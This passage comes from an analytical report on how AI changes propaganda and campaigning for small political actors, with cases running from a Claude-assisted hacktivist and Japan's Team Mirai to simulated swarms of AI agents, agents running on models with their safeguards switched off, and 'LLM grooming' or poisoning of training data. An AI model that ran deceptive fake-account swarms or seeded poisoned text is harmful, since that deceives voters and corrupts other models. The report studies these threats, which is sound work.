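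Larger actors gained as well. In the same report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to automate much of its work against more than 20 organisations. The company argues that AI has levelled the playing field by giving people without a state's resources methods that only states could afford. That is probably true of skill, but a state still has salaried staff, protection from arrest and knowledge of how to use the stolen files.

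### Phineas Fisher, before AI

A lone hacktivist could already do serious damage before language models. Between 2014 and 2016, someone calling themselves Phineas Fisher broke into two companies that sold spyware to governments, Gamma Group and the Italian firm Hacking Team, as well as a Catalan police union and Turkey's ruling party. Fisher stole about 400 gigabytes of data from Hacking Team and claimed the attack took about 100 hours of work. Nobody has publicly established who Fisher was, or whether Fisher was one person.

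At Fisher's pace, 14 break-ins would take 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. The hacktivist of 2026 apparently needed a month or two. But a spyware company is probably harder to break into than a local party's website, so the time saved may be less than this comparison suggests. Fisher also had rare skill and published accounts of the methods in the hope that others would copy them, but few did so with comparable success. If Claude can supply that skill to people who lack it, more people will be able to carry out such attacks, which matters more than how quickly one expert can work.

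Fisher publicised the Hacking Team leak in July 2015 by taking over the company's Twitter account and announcing it there. WikiLeaks put more than a million of the company's emails into a searchable archive, and journalists reported on its dealings with repressive governments. In 2016 Italy withdrew the company's general licence to export its software. Fisher's leak from Gamma a year earlier had received much less attention, and Gamma's spyware stayed on sale for years. The Hacking Team files were also more damaging and about ten times larger, so publicity was not the only difference between the two cases.

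Publishing stolen files does not guarantee that anyone will read them. CORRECTIV's reporters had to check and interpret the files from Dougan's computers before publishing a story about them. A language model can now sort a mailbox of 15,000 messages in an afternoon, which removes one obstacle for a hacktivist or a small newsroom. An editor still has to decide the story is worth running, and readers have to care about it. Anthropic gives no figures for visitors to the 2026 hacktivist's sites and describes no resignation or lost election that followed.

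The search engine for individuals, by contrast, can do harm with hardly any visitors. A party member loses their privacy, and perhaps their job, if one hostile neighbour or employer looks them up. People who know such a site exists may also hesitate to join or donate to a party, even if nobody searches for their names.

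## Open campaigning with AI: Japan's Team Mirai and the 2026 US midterms

The hacktivist worked through stolen accounts, but most small political actors campaign under their own names. They want people to join them or vote for them, so they have less reason to hide their use of AI. For the working paper *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, which both held national elections in 2024. The Indian consultants and influencers who made political content mostly used AI to persuade, rather than to produce the wave of deceptive deepfakes that fact-checkers and journalists had expected. They often made their use of AI obvious to reduce their legal and reputational risks.

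The best test of what open campaigning with AI can do for a newcomer is Japan's Team Mirai, which was founded in May 2025 and won 11 seats in the lower house of parliament nine months later.

### An AI candidate in Tokyo

Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in July 2024, aged 33. According to *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), he had no party or campaign organisation and no money for advertising. He trained an AI avatar on his manifesto, and it answered 8,600 questions on a livestream that ran continuously for 17 days. Answering them himself at three minutes each would have taken Anno 430 hours, more than the 408 hours in 17 days.

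He also posted the manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers suggest changes to each other's code, and invited the public to edit it. One user proposed public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus, and Anno adopted the idea within a day.

Anno came fifth of 56 candidates with 154,638 votes, or 2.3%, a strong result for an independent. But he was not an ordinary citizen. His background included a chatbot company he had founded, a second company that sold AI services to Mitsubishi Corporation and Hitachi, a science fiction novel and a place on a working group at the government's Digital Agency (Asia Times, 2026).

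Anno's avatar does not seem to have got him on television before the vote. *日記2024-07-10* (2024), an online diary that collects posts about the election, quotes a supporter who complained that the mass media had not given Anno one second until they saw the result, then immediately invited him on. One supporter's memory is weak evidence, but the diary also quotes a complaint, apparently by Anno himself, that his avatar had more news value than "AI Yuriko" because it could take questions. AI Yuriko was an AI version of the incumbent governor, Yuriko Koike, so Anno's best-known opponent was using the same kind of technology even in his first campaign.

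### What Team Mirai's tools did

Anno founded Team Mirai, meaning "Team Future", in May 2025, and it won one seat in the upper house that July. It aimed for five seats in the lower house election of 8 February 2026 and won 11, with 3,813,750 votes, according to the official results (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *衆議院議員総選挙・最高裁判所裁判官国民審査結果調*, 2026). The AI's output also grew, but much more slowly than the party's vote.

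| Election | Votes | Share of votes | Result | Questions the AI answered | Questions per 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor of Tokyo, 2024 | 154,638 | 2.3% | Fifth of 56 | 8,600 | 5.6 |
| Upper house, 2025 | 1,517,890 | 2.6% | 1 seat | 24,309 | 1.6 |
| Lower house, 2026 | 3,813,750 | 6.7% | 11 of 465 seats | nearly 39,000 | 1.0 |

Even if every question in 2026 had come from a different person who then voted for the party, the questioners would have supplied only 1% of its votes. More people watched than asked questions. In the notes *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data*, Nishio (2025), an engineer who worked with the team, counts 271,668 views of about five minutes each for the "AI Anno" system in 2025. But Nishio also counts 7.9 million views for the party's YouTube channel, about 29 times as many, and 5.2 million in 30 days for its short videos on Instagram.

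Team Mirai also printed a phone number in the official election bulletin, which local authorities distribute to households, and invited voters to call AI Anno with questions. The system took 1,350 calls, which averaged a little over three minutes.

The tools gave the party far more suggestions than it could have collected by hand. In 2024 people needed to know how to use GitHub to contribute, and Anno's team received 104 proposals and accepted 85, by Nishio's count. For 2025 the team built a chatbot that discussed an idea with a voter and then filed the proposal itself. The new manifesto drew about 9,700 suggestions, 98% of them through the bot. The party accepted 348, including 190 from the bot, which works out to about 2% of the bot's suggestions and roughly four in five of the others. The bot therefore more than doubled the number of accepted proposals, but somebody had to deal with about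 fifty of its suggestions for each one the party accepted. Anno still decides what goes into the manifesto.

Another tool interviews people about a bill, asking why they hold their views and how those views would apply to particular cases. By December 2025 it had conducted more than 8,200 interviews totalling about 5,000 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. That averages 37 minutes per interview, but Schneier and Sanders say that most conversations were short, so the total may include time when people had left the window open. Anno knows that participants are not a representative sample, and he uses the interviews to find arguments he had missed rather than to count opinions.

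The party's engineers wrote these programs with heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They also built a site that explains bills before the Diet, Japan's parliament, and another that shows where the party's money goes. AI let a small team release all this quickly. It probably helped them less than it would help a party without programmers, since they could have written the software themselves with more time. A group that cannot write software gains more, because the party publishes its code for anyone to use.

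### Why people voted for Team Mirai

Analysts mostly credit Team Mirai's success to its tax policy. Food prices were rising, and parties from the Communists to the right-wing Sanseito promised to cut the consumption tax on food. According to *The Untold Story of Japan's Election* (Chai and Crabtree, 2026), Team Mirai was the only party that clearly rejected a cut. It instead offered lower social insurance premiums and tax reductions for families with children. This made it the only choice for voters who opposed a cut because they worried about the national debt. Those voters included many economists; in a survey of 50 economists, 88% disagreed that abolishing the tax on food would benefit the economy. The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, also reports that analysts saw the tax position as critical, and that the party did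 particularly well among urban voters in their 40s and 50s.

The tools may have contributed to the policy. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, report that the party reviewed dozens of public suggestions on the tax before settling its position. But a party doesn't need a chatbot to oppose a tax cut, and Anno would have faced the same decision without one.

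The party also won 11.4% of voters who backed no party, according to the exit poll in Jiji Press' *25 Pct of Nonpartisan Voters Back LDP in Proportional Representation* (2026). Some of them may have wanted a party of engineers that promised self-driving buses. The election figures can't separate votes for AI as a policy from votes won by using AI as a campaign tool.

Japan's electoral system turned this support into seats. Voters cast one ballot for a local candidate and another for a party, and parties share 176 seats in proportion to the second. All of Team Mirai's 11 seats came from party ballots. Its six local candidates all lost, averaging about 26,000 votes, roughly an eighth of the votes in a typical district, so the party would have won no seats with the same support in a system that had only district seats.

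Team Mirai could have won more seats with more candidates, which a language model cannot supply. During the campaign it withdrew its leading candidate in the Kinki region, around Osaka, after learning that he had worked for a company whose executives had been arrested for accounting fraud. It then won enough votes there for two seats but had nobody eligible to take them, so they went to other parties. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) also ran short of candidates and gave up 14 seats (Asia News Network, *Japan's ruling party cedes 14 Lower House seats to other parties*, 2026), some of which may have gone to Team Mirai.

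Anno's profile mattered less than one might expect, at least in 2025. In upper house elections, voters can write either a party's name or a candidate's on the ballot. Of Team Mirai's 1.5 million voters, 239,349 (about 16%) wrote Anno's name. This share is only a rough guide to his influence, because some people who wrote the party's name surely did so because of him.

Money and volunteers also helped Team Mirai. Qualifying parties receive public subsidies, and its first was 48 million yen, or about $300,000, according to the ministry's *令和７年分政党交付金の変更決定等* (2025). Sanders and Schneier give a higher figure of about $1 million. The party used some of its public money to hire engineers. It had only about 2,600 members in February 2026, but its volunteer app, Action Board, recorded about 100,000 actions a day before the election. The app works much like a game, awarding volunteers points for putting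 up posters or handing out leaflets, but also for following the party's accounts, so many of those actions may have taken only a second.

Between July 2025 and February 2026 the party's vote grew two and a half times, while the number of questions its chatbot answered grew by about 60%. In those months the party also gained a seat in the Diet and a subsidy, and fought an election about a tax on which it disagreed with the other parties. These changes probably brought in most of the new votes. Chai and Crabtree cite no survey of whether voters had used the chatbot. Such a survey could test the chatbot's effect, but it would need to separate people whom the chatbot persuaded from supporters who had already chosen the party.

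The chatbot ran on Claude, and online critics objected that a foreign company's rules limited what a Japanese party could say. After the party published the code, readers found a list of terms that the bot would not discuss in detail. This strengthened the complaint that the party avoided difficult subjects.

### When larger rivals use the same tools

Team Mirai gives its software away, and larger parties have adopted it. The Democratic Party for the People launched its own version of the Action Board app, but its proportional vote still fell by about 600,000 between the 2024 and 2026 elections, so the app alone does not guarantee growth. The LDP, which won 316 of the 465 seats, has agreed to use Team Mirai's sites on bills and party finances. The LDP's 2026 party subsidy was 15.4 billion yen, about 27 times Team Mirai's 568 million (the ministry's *令和８年分政党交付金の交付決定*, 2026), so it can hire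 many more people to build on the same code.

Rivals can also take away a newcomer's audience without copying its tools. Sanseito had done well in 2025, when clips of its leader's street speeches spread widely. In 2026 it won half the seats it had aimed for. According to Japan Today (2026), its leader told reporters that social media users had instead watched videos of the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi.

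In the United States, the large actors dominated. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the midterm elections, and that Republican-affiliated groups accounted for about 90% of it. Both parties could buy the same models, so access does not explain the imbalance. The figure measures the cost of showing the advertisements, which AI does not reduce. At the 5 cents per showing that Chen and colleagues used for YouTube, $187 million would buy about 3.7 billion showings. The spending figure does not measure how many votes the advertisements won.

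There is much less evidence on small American campaigns. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) mentions a politician in Georgia who used AI to make blog posts, campaign images and podcasts, which would otherwise need a writer, a designer and a sound editor. It gives no audience figures. Sanders and Schneier wrote in March 2026 that very few American politicians were using AI to listen to the public, although Team Mirai's code was free to use. An American candidate who copied Anno would also face a more sceptical public, since Americans are about twice as likely as Japanese people to say they are more worried than excited about AI's growing role in daily life.

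A small campaign can gain on a large one and still remain far behind. Suppose one campaign has $5,000 and another has $5 million. Each needs a video that costs $2,000 to make, and each spends the rest of its money showing the video at 5 cents per showing.

| Campaign | Showings if the video costs $2,000 | Showings if AI makes it for free | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, $5,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 | 67% |
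| Large, $5 million | 99.96 million | 100 million | 0.04% |

The large campaign's lead shrinks from 1,666:1 to 1,000:1. The small campaign gains in relative terms, but few voters would notice. The large campaign could also use AI to make hundreds of versions of the video and test them against each other, which would be hard for a campaign with only 100,000 showings.

Answering questions is different, because the voter comes to the campaign and each answer costs almost nothing. A party with 14 candidates can answer as many questions as the LDP can. Team Mirai had a worse shortage of staff than the LDP, and AI removed it, so the newcomer probably gained more from AI, much as unknown candidates gained more than incumbents from joining Twitter. But the party still needed people to ask questions, and a tax policy that no rival offered seems to have attracted more of them than the chatbot did.

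## AI that does the distributing: agent-run accounts and sites written for chatbots

Team Mirai's chatbot could answer any number of questions, but voters had to come to it. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to operate other software and carry out tasks with little supervision, could go looking for voters. It could open social media accounts, follow people, reply to them and build a following. If agents do this well, distributing messages becomes nearly as cheap as generating them, and the sceptics lose their main argument. A campaign could also have real supporters post AI-written messages from their own accounts, or publish material on websites for chatbots to find and repeat.

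### Swarms of AI-run accounts

The best-known warning is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim in varied words, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human oversight. They accept that the Internet Research Agency's 2016 tweets had no detectable effect on opinions. But they think the agency was slow and expensive because it relied on human staff, and that AI removes those limits.

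A swarm of AI agents could study who follows whom, find the communities most likely to listen, and join them using their slang. It could test thousands of versions of a message and keep the ones that worked. Platforms catch fake accounts partly by looking for groups that behave too much alike, and agents could avoid detection by posting at different times in different styles.

Some of these tactics would work without a large following. Suppose one opponent of the incinerator ran 200 fake accounts posing as neighbours. The accounts chat about football and roadworks in the town's Facebook groups for a year, then all turn against the incinerator. Real residents might conclude that most of the town opposed it, because people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, and they would take the accounts for 200 people who had each made up their own mind. Schroeder and colleagues call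 this "synthetic consensus". They describe such harms as conditional, since much depends on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

### Simulations and small models

Most of the evidence that agents can coordinate comes from simulations. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of X with 50 accounts, all run by a language model. Ten were operators promoting a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom disagreed with the campaign. In the first version, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they met every five rounds to review their results and agree on tactics.

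The operators coordinated without being told how. When they knew only the goal, 82% of their re-shares were of one another's posts, and 96% were when they knew their teammates. As coordination improved, ordinary users re-shared the average operator's post more often, from 0.75 times in the first version to 1.02 in the second and 1.19 in the third. But they commented no more often, and the operators' audience did not become more varied. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) reports consistent results from a later version with 500 agents.

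One in five accounts was an operator, a far larger share than any campaign could reach on a real platform. The ordinary users were also language models, so they didn't get bored or log off as real people do.

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated a larger population of 10,000 civilians and compared runs with and without 1,000 operators. The operators raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by about 0.13 each on a scale from 0 to 10. In a separate design they lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. Each time a civilian saw a relevant post, the software changed that civilian's opinion by a formula:

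change = persuasiveness of the post × trust in its source × weight given to that civilian × weight for repetition × rate for that subject × direction × confidence of the rating

A language model rated each post's persuasiveness, and the researchers built the formula and set its other assumptions. The simulation shows how far a campaign would move opinion if those assumptions were right. The researchers say the results do not estimate real-world persuasion, though Olejnik wrote more boldly on his blog that AI systems "can now operate the whole information campaign". The simulation supports a narrower version of that claim, since agents planned the campaign, wrote the posts and adjusted their tactics. However, the platform let them open 1,000 accounts and never banned any.

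In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) ran four models that a small actor could afford, since they fit on a good home computer. He gave them eight political personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic far-right commenter, and had them reply to 180 Reddit discussions. One of the four models then scored all 11,520 replies for how well they fitted the persona. The choice of persona affected the replies more than the choice of model, and the personas became more extreme when they had to answer a counter-argument. Their consistency might give them away, since real people vary more. The study shows that one person could run such personas, but no human read the replies for it, so it doesn't show whether anyone would listen to them.

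### Whether a swarm has reached real people

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, 2026) reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel used hundreds of agents for political campaigns. The agents ran on Chinese open-weight models, mostly with the safeguards switched off. They opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with false posts. US officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times agents had handled every stage of a campaign. The campaigns were crude. Fake accounts were also already easy to get, since Boris in Veles bought about 200 for $100 or less.

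A month later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels of automation. At the first, people use AI to write or translate. At the second, people direct invented personas, as the operators of the Malaysian platform with 1,000 accounts apparently did. At the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to reactions, and at the fourth, they also revise the campaign's goals. Most operations that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed belong to the first two levels.

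Data from X also suggests that agents have changed little so far. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the company Two Six Technologies of covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts from 2024 to 2026, found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country, with no major increase. The accounts halved their output over the period and used more images and languages. The typical account received one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. About 15 pro-Russian accounts a year did much better, with tens of thousands of followers and 17 to 22 reactions per post, although some of the reactions came from other fake accounts.

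That analysis left out accounts that never mention Russia, China or Ukraine, so it might miss a well-run swarm and would miss the 200 invented neighbours. The New York Times has counted 304 AI-generated pro-Trump influencers on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube since January 2026, according to The Disinformation Observer's *This Week In Disinformation 19* (2026). Nobody knows who runs them. They could be a political campaign or a moneymaking scheme like the Veles sites.

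The best evidence that AI-run accounts can influence real people is still the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment, although a researcher checked every reply and the forum's users had asked for arguments. Oda, Makovi and colleagues tested a simpler method in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026). Accounts that appeared to be run by humans or bots gave Reddit users symbolic awards, some of which praised the users' logic or moral integrity. The researchers concluded that users may be fairly resistant to such simple manipulation, but not necessarily to bots that hold conversations.

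### Supporters who post from their own accounts

A party with 5,000 members already has access to 5,000 real accounts, whose followers know the people behind them. If each member has 200 followers and none overlap, a message they all post could reach a million people. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which a central organiser has AI write posts for real people to publish as their own.

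An organiser sends an instruction through an app, such as "oppose the new tax bill". A language model then writes a different post for each member in the style of their earlier posts, and the member publishes it with a couple of taps. The software can track which posts do well and adjust the next instruction. In the most automated version, it also chooses the subject.

Parts of this are already on sale. The platform LogiVote writes unique comments for users to post from their own accounts, and it has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. An earlier app, Act.IL, organised volunteers to spread political messages until 2022. A party that already had a volunteer app like Team Mirai's Action Board would only need to add a text generator.

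Ordinary volunteers do not hide that they are working together. A canvasser says which party sent them, and people carrying identical placards at a rally are plainly part of one group. But when a hidden organiser gets 5,000 real people to post differently worded complaints about a tax bill on the same evening, their friends may think they all reached the same view on their own.

It is sometimes hard to say when this becomes deceptive. A member who asks a chatbot to help express their own opinion is doing nothing wrong, and trade unions and churches have long given supporters letters to copy. Kunst and colleagues consider both the argument that these apps let ordinary people pool their influence against wealthy opponents and the argument that the apps turn those people into mouthpieces. The first argument is more convincing when members believe what they post and the organiser is publicly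 known.

The AI mainly adds variety to the posts. Volunteers could always paste a slogan, but platforms and friends could easily spot a thousand identical posts. Real people's accounts are also harder to ban. Meta used to define forbidden coordination as people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing. According to research that Kunst and colleagues cite, it now concentrates on "adversarial threat actors", so it tends to leave coordinated domestic supporters alone.

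Kunst and colleagues do not measure whether the method changes opinions. It could plausibly at least reach people, since Americans saw the Russian tweets of 2016 and the posts of deceptive Facebook networks in 2020 mostly because ordinary users shared them. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect such mixtures of people and AI to come before autonomous swarms, because people supply accounts, local knowledge and credibility. But the organiser has to recruit members and keep them willing to post, and their friends may tire of repeated posts about the same issue. An exile movement with 5,000 scattered sympathisers could gain a good deal from such an app, but a lone activist would gain almost nothing.

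### Websites written for chatbots

Developers train chatbots on text from the web, so a campaign's claims may end up in the training data if they appear on enough pages. Many chatbots also search the web while answering a question and repeat what they find. Either way, claims on a website that almost nobody visits could reach people through a chatbot.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, seems to be an attempt to influence chatbots. It publishes the same articles across hundreds of web addresses, its pages are awkward to use, and it has few human readers. Schroeder and colleagues infer from this that its intended audience is the software that collects text for language models, and they call the tactic "LLM grooming". The network's design fits that explanation but does not show that the tactic works.

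Small amounts of false text can affect a model. In one experiment that Kunst and colleagues describe, researchers replaced 0.001% of a model's medical training text with misinformation. The model then gave harmful answers but still did well on standard tests. But the researchers controlled the training data, whereas a campaign can only publish pages and hope that developers collect them. States have an advantage here because few small actors could publish as much. Waight and colleagues, whose work Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite, found material coordinated by the Chinese state in training data and showed that additional training on it made open-weight models more favourable to China's leaders.

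Tests of how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims have produced very different results. In March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Researchers who replied in the HKS Misinformation Review, a Harvard journal, tested four chatbots later that year and found that about 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. Part of the gap is probably because NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had promoted. The researchers argue that chatbots cite such sites mainly because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. On this view, publishing hundreds of copies of an article does little to make chatbots repeat it.

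The second study was small, but its explanation makes sense, and it matters more for small actors than for Russia because many local disputes are data voids. Someone who asks a chatbot about the incinerator may get an answer based on a council notice, the developer's website and the residents' page. The residents could therefore reach that person with one clear, accurate page, which they could write without a language model. A dishonest rival could also reach that person with a false page.

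However, few people will ask a chatbot about an incinerator in one town, since even national elections seldom come up. On subjects that many people ask about, chatbots have plenty of other sources. Fake articles could still, in principle, get into their answers. Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation that copies the websites of real newspapers, had fabricated articles in Google's index before the midterms. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) warns that chatbots, especially Grok, risk citing them.

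### The price of fake accounts

Swarms need accounts, and most platforms require a code texted to a phone number before they will open one. Vendors get round this by running thousands of SIM cards and selling the codes. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), Cambridge researchers describe their index, which tracks the daily price of these codes for more than 500 platforms. The table uses average prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

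| Country | Average price of one verification | Cost of 1,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

Verifications are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo ID. Local prices matter less on Facebook or X, where someone can register an account in Russia and use it to post about American politics. Verifications cost about 10 cents worldwide on X and Instagram and 11 cents on TikTok. They average $1.02 on WhatsApp and $0.89 on Telegram, which show other users the account's phone number, so a campaign needs local numbers. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, probably because campaigns were buying.

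Not every code works. When the Cambridge researchers tried to open American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. The cost of a usable account is

cost per working account = price of a verification ÷ share that work

At the average American price of 26 cents, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first vendor and at most 29 cents from the second. If the second vendor charges no more than that average, a thousand working accounts would cost under $300, which a lone activist could afford. But new accounts have no followers, so the activist would still have to find them.

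### Bans

The accounts also have to avoid being removed by platforms. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), a test for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought fake likes, comments and followers on seven platforms and traced 30,011 fake accounts that delivered them. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of these accounts, compared with 13% in the 2024 test. VKontakte removed 96%, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%.

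If a platform removed half of a swarm every five weeks, about 31 of 1,000 accounts would be left after 25 weeks. At TikTok's rate, about 815 would be left. These accounts sold spam, so accounts that behaved more like people would probably last longer. In the same test, the team's software could open accounts automatically on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube, but Facebook and Bluesky suspended the new accounts immediately.

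TikTok's low rate may partly reflect how little it catches without outside help. When Democracy Reporting International reported 735 accounts that impersonated parties or candidates during five elections in 2024 and 2025, TikTok removed 78.9% of them. In the NATO test, TikTok also removed fake activity from the posts the researchers reported and left it on the others. A small swarm that nobody reports may therefore last a long time.

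Posting quickly does little to protect fake accounts from bans. In October 2026, more than 1,000 Doppelgänger accounts produced an estimated 150,000 posts in three days by quoting other fake accounts' messages in busy conversations. By the next day, X's suspensions had reduced the visible posts to about 38,000, a quarter of the total. The operation also drew little authentic engagement.

### Limited human attention

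Someone who scrolls for half an hour a day and gives each post ten seconds sees 180 posts, however many agents are writing. Each post from a swarm that reaches that person displaces another, and rival swarms will compete for the same places. An early user of swarms, with few competitors, might gain much more than later ones.

Buying views is cheap by comparison. The NATO centre's team used fake accounts it had bought to run advertisements that received 206,234 views for €130, or about 63 cents per thousand. The advertisements drew only 200 likes, roughly one per thousand views. A small group with €130 can appear on people's screens without a swarm, but most people will scroll past.

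Some audiences are not on social media. Only 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, according to figures that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite, and radio was the most widely used source of news in the 38 countries surveyed. A swarm there would first reach journalists, teachers, politicians and other connected people. Its claims could spread well beyond the internet, but only if some of these people were convinced or careless enough to repeat them on air or in conversation. Models also work less well in many African languages, which makes the personas less convincing but also makes automated moderation less reliable.

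Swarms of AI-run accounts could make distribution harder for small actors. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect that if AI-written posts flood social media, platforms and users will rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame to decide what deserves attention. Some people may move to private groups. A new party with 300 followers would then find it harder to reach strangers, even if it had never used a fake account.

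## What the cases show about content and distribution

Between 1517 and 2026, pamphlets, cassettes, copied articles, translations and even hacking each became much cheaper for people with political aims. Some of the campaigns that followed changed a country, while others drew fewer than ten reactions on Facebook. The last column of the table lists what held each campaign back, which is often the best clue to what its organisers lacked.

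| Campaign | What became cheap | Who distributed | What it achieved | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luther, 1517 to 1525 | Printed pamphlets | Printers, pedlars, students, preachers | Many towns turned Protestant | Censorship and executions in the Low Countries, rival networks |
| American Anti-Slavery Society, 1835 | Steam-printed tracts | The US postal service | National attention, few Southern readers | Postmasters and mobs |
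| Khomeini, 1977 to 1979 | Cassettes and photocopies | Students, vendors, mosques | Helped to bring down the shah | Nothing the shah tried |
| New candidates on Twitter, 2009 to 2014 | Messages to strangers | Twitter users | A gain worth 1% to 3.1% of donations | Low Twitter use in many states |
| Russian protests on VK, 2011 | Coordination | VK users | More and larger protests, no lasting change | Arrests |
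| Veles websites, 2016 | Copied articles | Facebook groups and ranking | Advertising income | Google and Facebook bans |
| Net neutrality student, 2017 | Automated comments | None needed | 7.7 million comments, no visible effect | A majority that had already decided |
| CopyCop, from 2023 | Rewritten news | Influencers, for staged stories only | Over a million views for one post | Nobody to promote the rewrites |
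| Persuasion experiments, 2024 to 2026 | Arguing with each voter | Researchers, who paid participants | An average shift of 9.4 points in the largest trials | Few unpaid takers, fading effects |
| South Coast emails, 2025 | Perhaps nothing | A contact list of over half a million people | Over 20,000 emails before a 7–5 vote | Nothing, though their effect is uncertain |
| Rudnev campaign, 2025 | Articles and comments in Spanish | New Facebook pages, regional news sites | Several published articles, few reactions | No followers |
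| Rybar, 2026 | Posts in three languages | Its own channels and other accounts | 57 to over 150,000 views a tweet | Small followings, OpenAI's ban |
| "Bogus Bylines", 2025 to 2026 | Fluent English | Editors at about a dozen outlets | Almost 100 articles, little reaction | OpenAI's ban |
| "Dark Clark", 2026 | Internal reports, some forgeries | Schools, reporters, a politician | A story that spread from Lima to Europe | Its own reports, which helped to expose it |
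| Hacktivist with Claude, 2026 | Skilled hacking | None needed | Break-ins at 14 of 42 organisations | No known political result |
| Team Mirai, 2025 to 2026 | Answering voters, writing software | Volunteers, YouTube, the election bulletin | 11 seats in parliament | Too few candidates |
| AI agents running accounts, 2026 | Running fake accounts | Platforms' recommendations | No clear evidence of influence | Bans, no followers |

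The cases are not a representative sample, so counting them would prove little. It is more useful to ask how much AI helped each campaign, which depends on how much it reduces the cost of the tasks it is used for and what share of the campaign's total costs those tasks make up.

### How much AI saves on writing

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Micah Musser of CSET worked out when a propagandist saves money by having a model draft short social media posts and paying people to check them. A post written by hand costs

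w ÷ L

where w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a worker writes in an hour. A post drafted by a model costs

(w ÷ (α × L) + IC) ÷ p

Here α is how many times faster a worker can prompt the model and check a draft than write a post, IC is the price of generating one draft, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. Dividing by p accounts for discarded drafts.

Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms. The range for α, which is how many times faster a worker can check a draft than write a post, was 2 to 10 and came from studies of programmers using AI assistants. The price of generating a draft ranged from 0.06 to 2.4 cents. At the midpoints of these ranges, a worker earns $5.47 an hour, writes 15 posts an hour and checks drafts six times as fast. A post written by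 hand then costs about 36 cents, while a draft costs about 1 cent to generate and 6 cents to check. If three drafts in four are usable, a finished post costs 9 cents, a saving of 74%. If only one in five is usable, it costs 35 cents, which is almost no saving.

Musser repeated the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of values. On average, a model began to save money once about 25% of its drafts were usable. The threshold usually fell between 12% and 51%, a wide range mainly because nobody knew how much faster people can check drafts than write them. When 75% of drafts were usable, the average saving was over 67%, or about $3 million on a campaign of ten million posts, and a highly reliable model could save up to 70%. In a post for CSET, Musser called it "all but certain" that a well-run team of people and models would save a propagandist money on content.

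Few small actors will write ten million posts. With the same middle values, an activist who wants 1,000 posts would spend about 15 hours checking AI drafts instead of 67 hours writing. The cost model covers only content, and Musser warns that maintaining fake accounts often costs more. The model also leaves out any gain in quality, such as fewer mistakes in a foreign language, so it may understate how much AI helps an exile movement.

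The price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen sharply since 2023. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens (fragments of words) in March 2023. Two years later, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and did better on most benchmarks (Du 2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*). *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Running the newest models on the same benchmarks costs as much as before or more, because they do more reasoning before they answer, but a propagandist who wants short posts does not need the newest model.

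Cheaper models change Musser's result little, because most of the cost is paying people to check drafts. If 75% of drafts are usable, ten million posts require 13.3 million drafts. At GPT-4's 2023 price, generating them would have cost about $32,000, and paying people to check them about $810,000. At $1 per million tokens, ten times the price of Gemini 2.0 Flash's input, generating them costs about $530. If the checking cost stays the same, the total falls by less than 4%.

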